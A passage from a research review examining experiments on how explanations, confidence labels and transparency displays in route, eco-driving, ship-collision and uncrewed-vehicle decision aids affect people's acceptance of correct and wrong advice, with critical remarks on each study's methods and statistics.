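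The most likely explanation for the contrast is that people needed a different fact to catch the error in each experiment. In the convoy experiment, a commander sent messages confirming whether a marked hazard was real or had cleared. The operator received these among messages for other units, while also watching camera pictures for threats, and had to remember them when the agent later proposed a detour. If the agent gave fog as its reason and the commander had already reported that the fog had lifted, the word "fog" would remind the operator of that report, which showed the detour was unnecessary.

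In the online task, the word "accident" had no such use. Participants had nothing like the commander's reports to compare it with, and nothing else on the screen contradicted the claim that an accident had happened. The recommendation was wrong because of where the disruption was. Participants in both groups could discover the error from the position of the label, whatever the type of disruption.

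The reasons may even have misled people. If an assistant recommends a detour "to avoid a traffic jam", a listener will assume that the jam is on the current route. On the four maps with wrong recommendations, it was not. The reasons left out the jam's location and also implied a false one, so a driver who took them at face value would think they already knew where the jam was.

Neither team tested this explanation for the contrast, and the experiments differed in other ways. The convoy operators trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90 per cent on a test before they could start, while the online participants had written instructions and one example. Knowing the symbols and procedures well may have made the operators better able to use the reasons they were given. The convoy agent was also right only 66 per cent of the time, so its users had more errors to find and perhaps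 more cause to look for them.

The benefit of giving reasons was not robust. When the agent's messages also gave the age of its information, operators' acceptance of wrong recommendations rose again. In a second convoy experiment, where operators had more information about both routes, access to the agent's reasons had little effect on over-reliance. The online experiment adds a case in which similar reasons did harm.

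According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The online participants had no other tasks, so competing demands cannot explain why reasons made them perform worse. The contrast with the convoy operators is more surprising because they had several other tasks, and reasons still helped them.

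In both experiments, people who saw reasons gave more sceptical answers on questionnaires. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, operators who were given reasons but not the age of the information reported less trust in the agent and made the fewest mistakes. In the online experiment, people who saw reasons reported being more cautious but made more mistakes.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

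Harbarth and colleagues offer three explanations for their result. One is that reading the reasons used up participants' attention. Research on teaching materials has found that interesting but unnecessary details can distract learners from what they need to know, and an accident or a snowfall may be such a detail. Participants also had to look back and forth between the text and the map, which were some distance apart. The researchers call this explanation speculative because they did not measure mental effort.

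Distraction fits the pattern of choices, because a distracted person gets worse at checking in general, and so accepts more wrong recommendations and may also refuse a few more correct ones. But participants had a lot of time, and reading a few words about an accident should not stop anybody from looking at a map afterwards, unless they had already decided they were done.

Another explanation is that a named cause made the situation seem more real. Psychologists call how remote or abstract something feels its "psychological distance", and a specific accident feels closer than an unexplained delay. People might therefore have found the scenario more plausible and seen less need to examine it. The researchers did not measure how real or close the situation felt, so they have no direct evidence for this explanation.

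Lastly, people may follow advice more readily when it comes with any explanation at all. The researchers cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, in which people trusted a system whether its explanations were real or "placebic". A placebic explanation is worded like a reason but adds nothing to what the user already knows. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) summarises related findings from outside navigation. In one study, people agreed with recommendations more often when they received more information, even if it was fake. In another, people who could see the variables and weights behind a prediction were less able to correct it when it was wrong.

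Persuasion of this sort probably explains part of the result, but it cannot easily explain all of it. Persuasion should have raised h as well as f, and h had room to rise, because people who saw no reasons still rejected about 17 per cent of the correct recommendations. Instead, h fell slightly. The fall is small enough to be chance, but persuasion alone would not easily explain even an unchanged h. The result would fit better if the reasons made some people stop checking and others check less well.

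Small changes to the display could help separate these explanations. If people make mistakes because the text is too far from the map, moving the same words next to the warning label should reduce the mistakes, because people would be looking at the right place as they read. If people accept a route because any reason persuades them, moving the words should make little difference. Adding the location, as in "Accident on Station Road", would test whether people lacked the information they needed or had stopped checking. If the map also showed street names, participants could see at once that Station Road was not on the original route. It would also help to measure how long people spent on each map, since people who have stopped checking should decide faster, while distracted people should not.

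Harbarth and colleagues advise designers to think carefully before adding explanations that supply context but are not needed to judge the advice. They also suggest prompting people to think before accepting a recommendation, for instance by asking for their own answer first. They cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people tended to prefer the less demanding designs, even when they performed worse with them.

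### Reasons that contain evidence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave people more substantive reasons in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*. Their 54 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second also saw graphs for the two features that had mattered most to the prediction, showing, for example, what proportion of people with the same level of education earned more than $50,000. A third saw the prediction, the graphs and the AI's confidence.

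Every participant made 20 predictions at each of three levels of AI reliability. When the AI was right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, the added information had no significant effect on acceptance. When it was right 60 per cent of the time, people who saw the graphs accepted more of the correct predictions, and the researchers detected no change in their acceptance of wrong ones. Adding the confidence score had no further significant effect.

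This outcome is better than the one with the maps, perhaps because the graphs gave people relevant evidence. The proportion of university graduates who earn above the threshold helps predict whether a particular graduate does. Unlike the people choosing routes, these participants also learned after every decision whether they and the AI had been right, which may have kept them from trusting the graphs too much. With only 18 people in each group, however, a moderate rise in wrong acceptances could have gone undetected. The graphs also did not help people reject wrong predictions. Those with the fullest display took longer over their correct rejections but did not make more of them.

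### Checking a plan for delivery trucks

In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) came closer to the subject of the map experiment. They asked 247 people online to check plans for sending delivery trucks to different regions, and to change a plan if they could find a more profitable one. Four "bots" proposed the plans, which achieved 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent of the best possible result.

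The researchers varied transparency by showing each participant, before the start, either no explanation of how the plans were calculated, a written one, a flowchart or a set of worked tables. They predicted that more detailed explanations would produce more trust, but for the explanations, they reported only which one people preferred and how well people thought they understood it. People rated the flowchart as the hardest to understand. The article includes no comparison of trust or performance between the explanation groups, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether explanations change reliance.

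The experiment shows that distrusting an assistant is not enough to correct its mistakes. Participants trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, but they produced poorer plans with every imperfect bot than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suspect that people stuck too closely to the proposed plan. They may be right, but a perfect plan needs no correction, so people would do better with it even if the flawed plans did not unduly influence them. The experiment had no group that planned without a bot, which would have shown whether the bad proposals did harm. Participants who said they knew a lot about route planning tended to trust the bots more and perform worse, though both correlations were weak.

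### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the map experiment. The closest later study, *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), instead tested what happens when an AI gives correct advice with an incorrect explanation. In its experiment with 160 people, the incorrect explanations made people and AI perform worse together. People also did worse on the task after the collaboration ended, because they had picked up faulty ways of reasoning from the explanations.

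In navigation, a bad reason could do harm even when the recommended route is good. A driver who accepts a correct detour for a mistaken reason arrives on time but may apply the same reasoning at the next junction. The map experiment could not have detected this because it counted every accepted correct recommendation as a good decision and never had people choose a route without the assistant.

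## Eco-driving advice and a treasure-search game: explained advice is followed more

People followed an assistant more often when it gave reasons, both in a driving simulator and in a computer game. Both assistants were right nearly all the time, so the experiments can show whether reasons help people accept good advice, but they show little about how reasons affect their response to bad advice.

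### When the road signs disagree with the assistant

For *Driver adherence to recommendations from support systems improves if the systems explain* (2018), Thill, Riveiro and colleagues used a simulator at the University of Skövde in Sweden, built around a complete Volvo with screens in front and behind. They analysed 123 people's drives to an invented town, which took about ten minutes each. An eco-driving system recommended when to change gear and when to lift off the accelerator and coast, and a navigation system recommended turns. Both displayed their advice as if on the windscreen.

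Each system had a basic version, which showed only an icon, and an informative version, which added a few words of justification such as "Red traffic light" or "Avoid queue". Some drivers had no eco-driving system, making six groups of 19 to 22 people in all. The informative versions also awarded one to three stars for reacting quickly, so the stars may explain part of any difference between versions.

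The clearest result came from a T-junction where the navigation system recommended one road and the signs pointed to another. The system's route avoided a hold-up on the signposted road. About 75 per cent of drivers followed the system when it showed only an icon, and over 95 per cent did when it also gave a reason. Going by the published proportions, about 15 of the 59 drivers given only the icon followed the signs, compared with 3 of the 64 also given a reason. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in a thousand experiments.

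Results from the IGOR simulator had suggested that an explanation could help most when good advice looks wrong, as it did at this junction. The signs gave drivers a reason to go the other way, which largely avoids the problem of drivers who would have taken the recommended road anyway. A group with no navigation system would have shown how many of them there were. When nobody recorded people's first choices, Berger and colleagues use this kind of group to work out how many people would have disagreed with the advice, and then what share of them it persuaded.

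At a roundabout with the same kind of conflict, nearly everyone followed the navigation system, whether or not they were given a reason. Thill and colleagues suspect this was because the signs stood before the roundabout, not inside it, so drivers had no sign to compare with the icon when they chose an exit.

In interviews, drivers said the system's reasons made it easier to go against the signs. Some also trusted the system more because they could see the traffic jam it had mentioned. Drivers who saw the jam before turning could use the reason to check the advice, but those who saw it afterwards had already accepted the reason on trust.

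### Earlier gear changes without higher adherence

The results for eco-driving are less clear than the article's title suggests. Thill and colleagues counted a recommendation as followed if the driver took the matching action within three seconds.

| Navigation | Eco-driving | Simulated fuel use (litres per 100 km) | Gear recommendations per drive | Gear advice followed | Coasting advice followed |
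|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 5.66 | – | – | – |
| Basic | Basic | 5.35 | 11.0 | 94% | 96% |
| Basic | Informative | 5.34 | 6.5 | 94% | 97% |
| Informative | None | 5.41 | – | – | – |
| Informative | Basic | 5.54 | 10.1 | 97% | 97% |
| Informative | Informative | 5.27 | 6.7 | 98% | 95% |

Drivers in every group followed almost all the eco-driving advice, so giving reasons could hardly raise adherence further. Among drivers with basic navigation, both versions of the eco-driving system saved fuel, but the version with reasons saved no more than the version with icons. The researchers emphasise that the group given reasons by both systems used between 3 and 11 per cent less fuel than the group with the least support. However, the group with the least support had no eco-driving system, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasons.

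Similarly, drivers with an eco-driving system coasted, with no pedal pressed, for more of the journey, but giving reasons for the advice did not increase coasting further. Reasons improved only gear changes. Among drivers with basic navigation, those who saw reasons for the eco-driving advice changed up at an engine speed 127 to 268 revolutions per minute lower than those who saw icons.

Drivers who saw reasons changed gear earlier, but they didn't follow a larger share of the advice or react to it faster. They also received about four fewer gear recommendations per journey. The system recommended a higher gear mainly when the engine was running fast. Most likely, the words "High engine speed" taught these drivers what triggered the icon, and they began changing gear before it appeared.

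*Compliance to eco-riding recommendations on an e-scooter*, another simulator study, reports that riders given eco-riding advice used 13 to 18 per cent less energy than riders without it on stretches with coasting recommendations, and 8 to 10 per cent less on stretches with no advice. An adherence rate does not capture the savings on stretches with no advice, because riders who have learned the rule no longer need the recommendation.

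### When only the navigation system gave reasons

Drivers did unexpectedly badly when their navigation system gave reasons but their eco-driving system showed only icons. They used more fuel on average than any other group with an eco-driving system. They also changed up a gear at engine speeds 115 to 323 revolutions per minute higher than drivers with the same navigation system and no eco-driving advice.

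Thill and colleagues suggest that drivers treated the two systems as one assistant and disregarded the part that gave no explanations. Drivers' answers about how intelligent the vehicle was suggested that they were judging both systems together. Drivers who proposed improvements to the navigation system asked for warnings of red lights and changes in the speed limit, which were functions of the eco-driving system.

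The behaviour fits this explanation only in part. The group followed 97 per cent of its gear recommendations and coasted more than drivers with no eco-driving system, so it was not disregarding eco-driving advice in general. If these drivers had ignored the advice, they should also have driven like those who had none, but their gear changes were worse. About 75 per cent of the group said that the navigation system had performed as expected, and 55 per cent said so of the eco-driving system. Drivers may simply judge an unexplained system to be worse when they can compare it with an explained one.

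When only the eco-driving system gave reasons, the navigation system had no matching problem. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis and call for more work to verify it. If they are right, testing an assistant alone may not show how people will respond to it in a car with several assistants.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on drivers' attention. About 90 per cent of drivers with the least support said they were fully aware of the traffic around them, compared with 55 per cent of those given reasons by both systems. But drivers given reasons by both systems more often regarded animals at the roadside as a hazard (about 80 per cent, compared with 55 per cent). Some drivers found the informative eco-driving system distracting, possibly because of the text. The researchers recorded eye movements but did not use them in the article, so its evidence on attention comes only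 from drivers' answers.

### Treasure Hunter: a reason for every option

The reasons in the Volvo were a few words long, whereas Luo, Du and Yang, in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency*, gave people a table comparing every available option. Their game, Treasure Hunter, hides a gold bar, one or more pits and a monster called a wumpus on a grid of 16 squares. The player uncovers one square at a time. A breeze means a neighbouring square has a pit, and a stench means one has the wumpus, so players can often work out which squares are safe. Players gain 500 points for finding the gold and lose 10 for each new square, 100 for a pit and 1,000 for meeting the wumpus, which also ends the map.

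An assistant used the same clues to recommend the next square and marked it with a red star. On half the maps, players saw only the star. On the other half, they also saw a table that listed, for each square they could move to, the chances of finding gold, a pit, the wumpus or nothing, and the expected score. A square known to be safe had an expected score of 250, one that might contain a pit but not the wumpus had 133, and one that might contain either had −150. In the SAT model, the table adds information at levels 2 and 3.

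The table ranked the squares sensibly, and players could learn from it why one square was safer than another, but its probabilities for the gold were too crude to rely on. The assistant gave every safe square a 50 per cent chance of containing the gold, although there was only one gold bar. With three safe squares, the chances added up to 150 per cent. The researchers had also chosen maps on which the gold was never next to the starting square, so a 50 per cent chance on the first move was always wrong.

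### Trust, acceptance and score over five maps

Thirty-four people, with an average age of 21, took part. The researchers lost four people's data to software faults and excluded two more for outlying scores, leaving 28. Excluding people for unusual scores is risky in a study of reliance, because following bad advice or refusing good advice can produce such scores.

Each person played five maps with the table and five without. The researchers varied which came first and told players that each half had a different assistant. After each map, players rated their trust on a nine-point scale.

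Trust rose steadily from map to map with the table, ending at about 8, but barely changed without it, ending at about 6.8. Luo and colleagues suggest that the game was too demanding for players to work out the assistant's strategy from the star alone. In an earlier threat-detection experiment by Yang and others, with a simpler task, trust rose with experience whether or not people saw the system's confidence level.

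Acceptance did not follow the same course as trust. Players accepted more recommendations with the table (p = 0.01), but the rate did not change significantly over the five maps. It was near 100 per cent from the start, so it could not rise much even if trust grew.

Luo and colleagues report that neither the table nor practice affected the score. However, they print t = 2.59 and p = 0.01 for both effects, which would mean that both were significant. These figures are identical to those for acceptance and look like a copying error, so the article contains no usable test of the scores.

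If the table did not improve scores, ties may be part of the reason. When the assistant calculated the same expected score for several squares, it picked one at random. The researchers counted choosing another of the tied squares as a refusal, even though it did not lower the player's expected score. Some of the extra acceptance may therefore have come from players switching between equally good moves. The researchers instead suggest chance in the game and a ceiling on performance as reasons.

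They also conclude that the table made trust better "calibrated", meaning closer to the level the assistant's performance justified. Playing alone, the assistant earned on average 91.1 per cent of the points available to a player who could see the whole map, so high trust was reasonable. But because the assistant was so good, this experiment could not have shown trust becoming too high. When the researchers ran it 20 times on each map, its scores varied so little that it cannot have met the wumpus. Unlike drivers in the simulated Seattle, who lost trust after false traffic reports, players of Treasure Hunter had no comparable run of errors to react to. A table that made any assistant look competent could have produced the same rise in trust.

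### Why following more advice may not mean relying on it better

Thill and colleagues' systems gave only accurate recommendations, so their reliability, r, was 1. Under that condition, any display that leads people to accept more of the advice helps, even if the reason it shows has no useful content. The rate at which drivers accept wrong advice, f, can't be measured here because they never received any wrong advice.

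In Treasure Hunter, 91.1 per cent is a share of the possible points, so it cannot be used as r. Some recommendations turned out badly, but each was the best option by the assistant's own calculation, and the researchers did not classify any as wrong. They report one acceptance rate for all recommendations. Neither experiment can therefore distinguish people who understood why the advice was good from people who would follow any advice that came with a reason.

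Earlier work by Thill's group came closer to testing this. In *The apparent intelligence of a system as a factor in situation awareness*, Thill, Hemeren and Nilsson (2014) varied the traffic and the type of navigation aid in a simulator. Drivers preferred to know why the aid had chosen a direction, though how it presented the reason mattered. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Digital Driving Advice Can Help Motorists Go Green* reports that in an earlier study, apparently this one, people preferred recommendations that came with a reason, even when these were wrong and led them into heavy traffic.

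That finding suggests that people can like being given reasons whether or not the advice is good. But the finding is about preference, and a driver who likes hearing reasons may still refuse a bad turn. Thill warns of dangerous overtrust in the same article.

The T-junction could provide a direct test if, on some drives, the system recommended a road with a visible queue and gave "Avoid queue" as its reason. Drivers shown this reason should refuse the advice more often than drivers shown only the icon if they use reasons to check advice, and less often if the words simply persuade them.

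### Spoken and language-model advice

Newer experiments with spoken advice include some wrong recommendations, but they don't test reasons in this way. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), 54 people in China responded to suggestions from a simulated automated car. A voice told them the system was 60, 90 or 99 per cent accurate, then advised them which route to take, whether to overtake or whether to avoid a possible collision. Each person made 36 decisions by pressing a key and never learned the outcomes.

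People followed more suggestions as the stated accuracy rose, and the difference between 60 and 90 per cent was significant, but the share they followed was always below the stated accuracy. The researchers did not test the effect of giving reasons or report separate rates for right and wrong suggestions. Those rates would have differed little anyway, because drivers could not check what the suggestions depended on, such as a vehicle in a blind spot.

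The experiment does show why low adherence can be sensible. Zhang and colleagues had asked 315 other people to rate the gain or loss from each combination of suggestion and decision, on a scale from −10 to 10. If a system that is 60 per cent accurate suggests not avoiding a possible collision, weighting the average ratings by that accuracy gives about 0.1 for following the suggestion and 2.4 for avoiding anyway. At 90 per cent accuracy, following is the better choice, with 2.1 against 0.8. In another experiment, with 54 people, the system was 90 per cent accurate but drivers had little time to decide, and they tended to make the cautious choice whatever the system suggested.

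Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Assistant*, used the language model GPT-4 to persuade people in a simulated Level 3 car to pay attention to the road. Their system tracked the driver's gaze and the road conditions, and gave friendly advice by voice and on a screen with a cartoon character. The same drivers also tried a comparison system that spoke fixed alerts such as "Raining outside". The researchers analysed data from 36 people, who could read tweets, send a message, drink water or fetch something from the back seat.

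Drivers did fewer of these activities overall with the persuasive system. On the quietest stretch, the average fell from 6.3 with plain alerts to 4.5. But in heavy evening traffic with poor visibility, it rose from 1.7 to 3.1, so drivers were doing more other things where they most needed to watch the road. Xiang and colleagues describe the more even pattern as balanced, but the increase in heavy traffic should worry designers. The article lists the session with plain alerts first and does not mention varying the order, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the difference.

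Drivers can also ask a language model for advice themselves. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), people drove more steadily with a ChatGPT-based voice agent than in the two other conditions. They asked it for driving guidance 19 times, including whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead. The steadier driving does not show whether they would have rejected a wrong answer about overtaking.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a driving experiment that varies the reasons a language model gives for its advice and reports separately how often people accept correct and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports these separately, but for a desk task in which people judge car listings using AI advice that comes with or without explanations.

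## Ship and uncrewed-vehicle experiments: which kind of information helps

Researchers have also studied two tasks outside the car: steering a ship clear of another and choosing an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. The aids in these experiments sometimes made mistakes, and the researchers reported separately how often people accepted correct and wrong advice. Some people learned in advance how the aid worked, some saw its confidence beside each recommendation, and some saw the calculation behind it. The evidence is strongest for showing the calculation, but this mostly helped people use correct advice and did little to help them reject wrong advice.

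### Explaining the aid's rules in advance

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied an aid called Caskade, which recommends how a ship should turn to avoid a collision. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students took part online, each completing 40 scenarios. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and students had eight seconds to respond. The ship had to turn in 32 scenarios, and Caskade recommended the correct direction in 28, a reliability of 87.5 per cent. Students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it erred. They saw a score after every scenario.

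Under the rules of navigation, the ship that gives way should pass behind the other, which in this task usually meant turning right. A 2020 version of Caskade did not account for this rule, and people often refused its recommendations to turn left. For the new experiment, the researchers changed the algorithm to add up penalties for passing too close, straying from the original course and breaking the rule, then recommend the direction with the lower total. They told students about these three factors beforehand, so students could infer that a recommendation to turn left already took the rule into account.

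Students accepted 61 per cent of the correct recommendations to turn left and 82 per cent of those to turn right. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61 per cent with 48 per cent in 2020 and attribute the increase to the explanation. That comparison is weak, because the new experiment had no control group and the researchers had changed the algorithm and the scoring as well as the instructions. The new algorithm recommended a left turn only when the turn's advantages outweighed the penalty for breaking the rule, so its left turns may have looked more sensible.

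The 2020 figures are also uncertain. The article's introduction gives 63 per cent acceptance for left turns and 71 per cent overall, while its results and discussion give 48 and 66 per cent. The two sets may cover different scenarios, but the new figures of 61 and 72 per cent are no real improvement on the higher set. The researchers also first report that safety improved, then conclude that the distance between the ships was equivalent to that in 2020.

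Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 per cent in 2020 to 68 per cent in the new experiment. If the explanation caused this, it did more to reduce over-reliance than to increase acceptance of correct advice. But each student saw only four wrong recommendations, and the comparison again lacks a control group. In the new experiment, students accepted turn recommendations almost as often when they were wrong as when they were correct (68 against 72 per cent), which gives a d′ of only about 0.1.

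Students would have done much better by accepting all of the aid's advice. Judging by their acceptance rates, they made good decisions in at most 67 per cent of the scenarios that required a turn, 20 points below the aid's reliability. The ships also passed closer together when students refused a correct turn (about 32 pixels apart) than when they accepted it (about 61), a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.40).

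### Confidence figures beside each recommendation

The second ship experiment had a control group. All 56 students learned about the three factors, but only half also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. The aid was correct in 24 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. It was wrong more often and showed lower confidence on difficult problems, in which turning left or right would leave the ships almost equally far apart.

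| Problems | Turn recommendations | Stated confidence | Actually correct | Accepted, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

The confidence figures had no detectable benefit. Students who saw them accepted 76 per cent of the correct recommendations, compared with 75 per cent for the other students. They also accepted 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51 per cent. Neither difference was significant (the effect sizes were 0.15 and 0.29 standard deviations), but the estimate for wrong recommendations is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 26 points more, so the confidence figures could have increased over-reliance considerably.

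The figures did not help, probably for two reasons. They fell by at most 15 points between easy and difficult problems, while the aid's actual accuracy fell by 42. They also never dropped below 65 per cent, so a student who believed them and had no view of their own should still have accepted every recommendation, unless wrongly accepting one was almost twice as bad as wrongly refusing one.

In this experiment, students who accepted the aid's wrong advice unexpectedly passed farther from the other ship (56 to 58 pixels) than those who refused it (about 21). Following wrong advice should have brought the ships closer together. The table's labels may be reversed, or the aid's errors may have concerned efficiency and the navigation rule more than safety. Pharmer and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so we cannot tell from these figures whether students who caught an error sailed more safely.

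### Harder problems and the link with trust

Students accepted the aid's advice less often on hard problems, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. This was partly because the aid gave more wrong advice on those problems, but acceptance of correct recommendations also dropped slightly between moderate and difficult problems (r = −0.12). The researchers think students learned from the scores that the aid was less reliable on hard problems and so trusted it less there. They also suggest that students may have overestimated their own ability.

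A simpler possible explanation is that most students would choose the correct direction on an easy problem without help, but would be closer to guessing on a difficult one. They would then disagree with correct advice more often on difficult problems, even if they trusted it just as much. The researchers did not ask for students' own choices before showing the advice, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

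Trust and compliance were only loosely related. The correlation between them was 0.45 in the first experiment and, in the second, 0.59 among students who saw confidence figures and 0.67 among those who did not. Squaring these figures shows that trust could statistically account for 20, 35 and 45 per cent of the variation in compliance. Students rated their trust at the end, so following the aid may have affected their ratings. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it.

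### Showing the calculation

People may learn from a confidence figure that a recommendation is doubtful, but not where to look for the mistake. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested a display that could show them where to look. They randomly assigned 193 people, mostly students in Western Australia, to medium or high transparency and to an aid that was 65 or 90 per cent reliable.

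On each of 120 missions, people chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. The importance of these qualities varied between missions. Hazards such as thunderstorms changed a vehicle's values for these qualities, but only if they lay on its path. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and people had up to 60 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The aid sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

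The medium display showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each quality, with bars for the final values. The high-transparency display added each vehicle's original values, symbols for the hazards the aid had counted, and how much it had added or subtracted for each hazard. It also outlined the better vehicle's bar in green.

This makes errors easier to find. Suppose the map shows that a storm adds 14 minutes to a journey, but the aid adds only 10. With the medium display, a person has to find the original travel time, add 14 and compare the result with the aid's total. With the high-transparency display, the person can compare the 10 directly with the 14. If the aid has left out the storm, the storm's symbol is missing from the bar. In the online route-choice experiment, by contrast, people were given an accident or snowfall as the reason, but not its location, which they needed.

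| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Wrong plan rejected (90% reliable aid) | 67% | 65% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The top row uses a stricter measure than h, the acceptance of correct advice. The aid could make a calculation error and still recommend the better vehicle, so Gegoff and colleagues counted a success only if people both accepted the correct plan and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Part of the rise from 88 to 94 per cent may have come from people recognising harmless errors rather than accepting more correct plans.

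The added detail kept a less reliable aid from lowering people's success with correct plans. With the medium display, success was about one standard deviation lower when the aid was 65 per cent reliable than when it was 90 per cent reliable. With the high-transparency display, there was no significant difference.

Across both levels of reliability, transparency had no significant effect on how often people rejected wrong plans. With the high-transparency display, people rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans from the less reliable aid but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the display less closely when the aid was usually right. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported p value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test and the display's effect did not differ significantly between the two levels of reliability. The more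 reliable aid, which was correct 90 per cent of the time, also gave each person at most 12 wrong plans.

The faster decisions are consistent with people checking no more thoroughly than before. The high-transparency display made checking easier, but people may have used this to finish sooner instead of searching for more errors. The researchers did not record eye movements, so they could not tell whether people had skipped the calculation or looked at it and missed the error.

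Average trust was 3.1 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.3 for the less reliable one. Transparency made no significant difference to trust. Chen and colleagues wanted trust to depend on how well an agent performs, and here it apparently did. But the instructions had described one aid as "highly reliable" and the other as "only reasonably reliable", which may have contributed to the difference.

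### Confidence labels on uncrewed-vehicle advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested confidence information and a display of the aid's calculation in one experiment. The 131 students each completed 100 missions with a basic display, which showed only the importance of each quality, and 100 with the full calculation. The aid was 75 per cent reliable. About half the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent.

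When people were shown the calculation, they accepted more correct plans, and their rejection of wrong plans did not change significantly. They therefore became better at telling correct plans from wrong ones, although they also became more willing to accept advice overall. A display with these effects improves decisions as long as the aid is sometimes right. People also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

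Students with the confidence labels did no better overall than students without them, but they did use the labels. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, they accepted fewer correct plans and fewer wrong ones, took longer and reported more workload. Their ability to tell correct plans from wrong ones did not differ significantly between the two labels. The labels changed how readily students accepted plans in general, and showing the calculation as well did not alter that effect.

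Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft explain the lack of an overall benefit by saying that the two labels, which appeared equally often, roughly cancelled each other out. A rough calculation, however, suggests a small benefit. In 100 missions, 50 plans were labelled "highly confident", of which 45 were correct, and 50 were labelled "somewhat confident", of which 30 were correct. If the labels led people to accept 5 percentage points more of the highly confident plans and 5 points fewer of the somewhat confident ones, they would make about two more good decisions on the highly confident plans and half a good decision fewer on the others. A net gain of 1.5 good decisions per 100 would be hard to detect with about 65 people in each group.

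In this example, the extra scepticism towards "somewhat confident" plans does harm, because most of those plans are correct. By contrast, a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft discuss, gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Its advice was correct 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when its confidence was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less prone to over-rely on it than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, which made sense because most of it was wrong.

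A confidence estimate beside a two-way choice is therefore most useful when it can fall low enough to make refusal the better option, which it never did in the ship or uncrewed-vehicle experiments. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft add that graded alarms had helped in experiments where people were busy with another task, perhaps because those people had less time to check for themselves. The results also may not apply to continuous uncertainty displays in cars, which drivers can consult before they face a decision.

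### Time pressure, reminders and a choice of display

Checking a calculation takes time, even when the display makes it easy. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for a similar uncrewed-vehicle task. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Higher transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the loss caused by time pressure. A driver approaching a junction may have even less time and must also watch the road.

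In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and examine the display carefully. The feedback did not improve their accuracy, but higher transparency did.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants decide when to see the calculation. The researchers expected people to study it more thoroughly if they had asked for it. Across two experiments, participants chose to see it on 41 per cent of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult. Participants used the advice no more accurately than when the researchers chose the display.

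In those experiments, showing the calculation also failed to produce its usual benefit. It made people faster but not more accurate. The first experiment had 73 participants, enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the group's earlier ones. People switched between displays at random from mission to mission, instead of completing 100 missions with each as in the 2024 experiment, so they may have used the same checking routine for both.

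### What the reviews find

The newest pooled result comes from the same group, Tatasciore and colleagues, who combined their uncrewed-vehicle experiments. Higher transparency made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 experiments alone, but it comes from one laboratory and covers one type of task and one way of showing a calculation. The group also notes that with higher transparency, people have sometimes rejected wrong advice just as often and sometimes less often.

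Broader reviews disagree on whether transparency improves performance and by how much. Pharmer and colleagues summarise a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency improves performance both when automation works normally and when it fails. Pharmer and colleagues call the effect on accuracy large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, concludes from ten studies that one cannot say transparency improves performance on average.

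Narrative reviews, which describe results without combining them statistically, are mostly favourable to transparency. Pharmer and colleagues cite a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), as finding that transparency generally helps. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), an earlier review of five studies, found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that in some studies further information made it worse. In one of the five, people understood the situation better when they saw the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed uncertainty.

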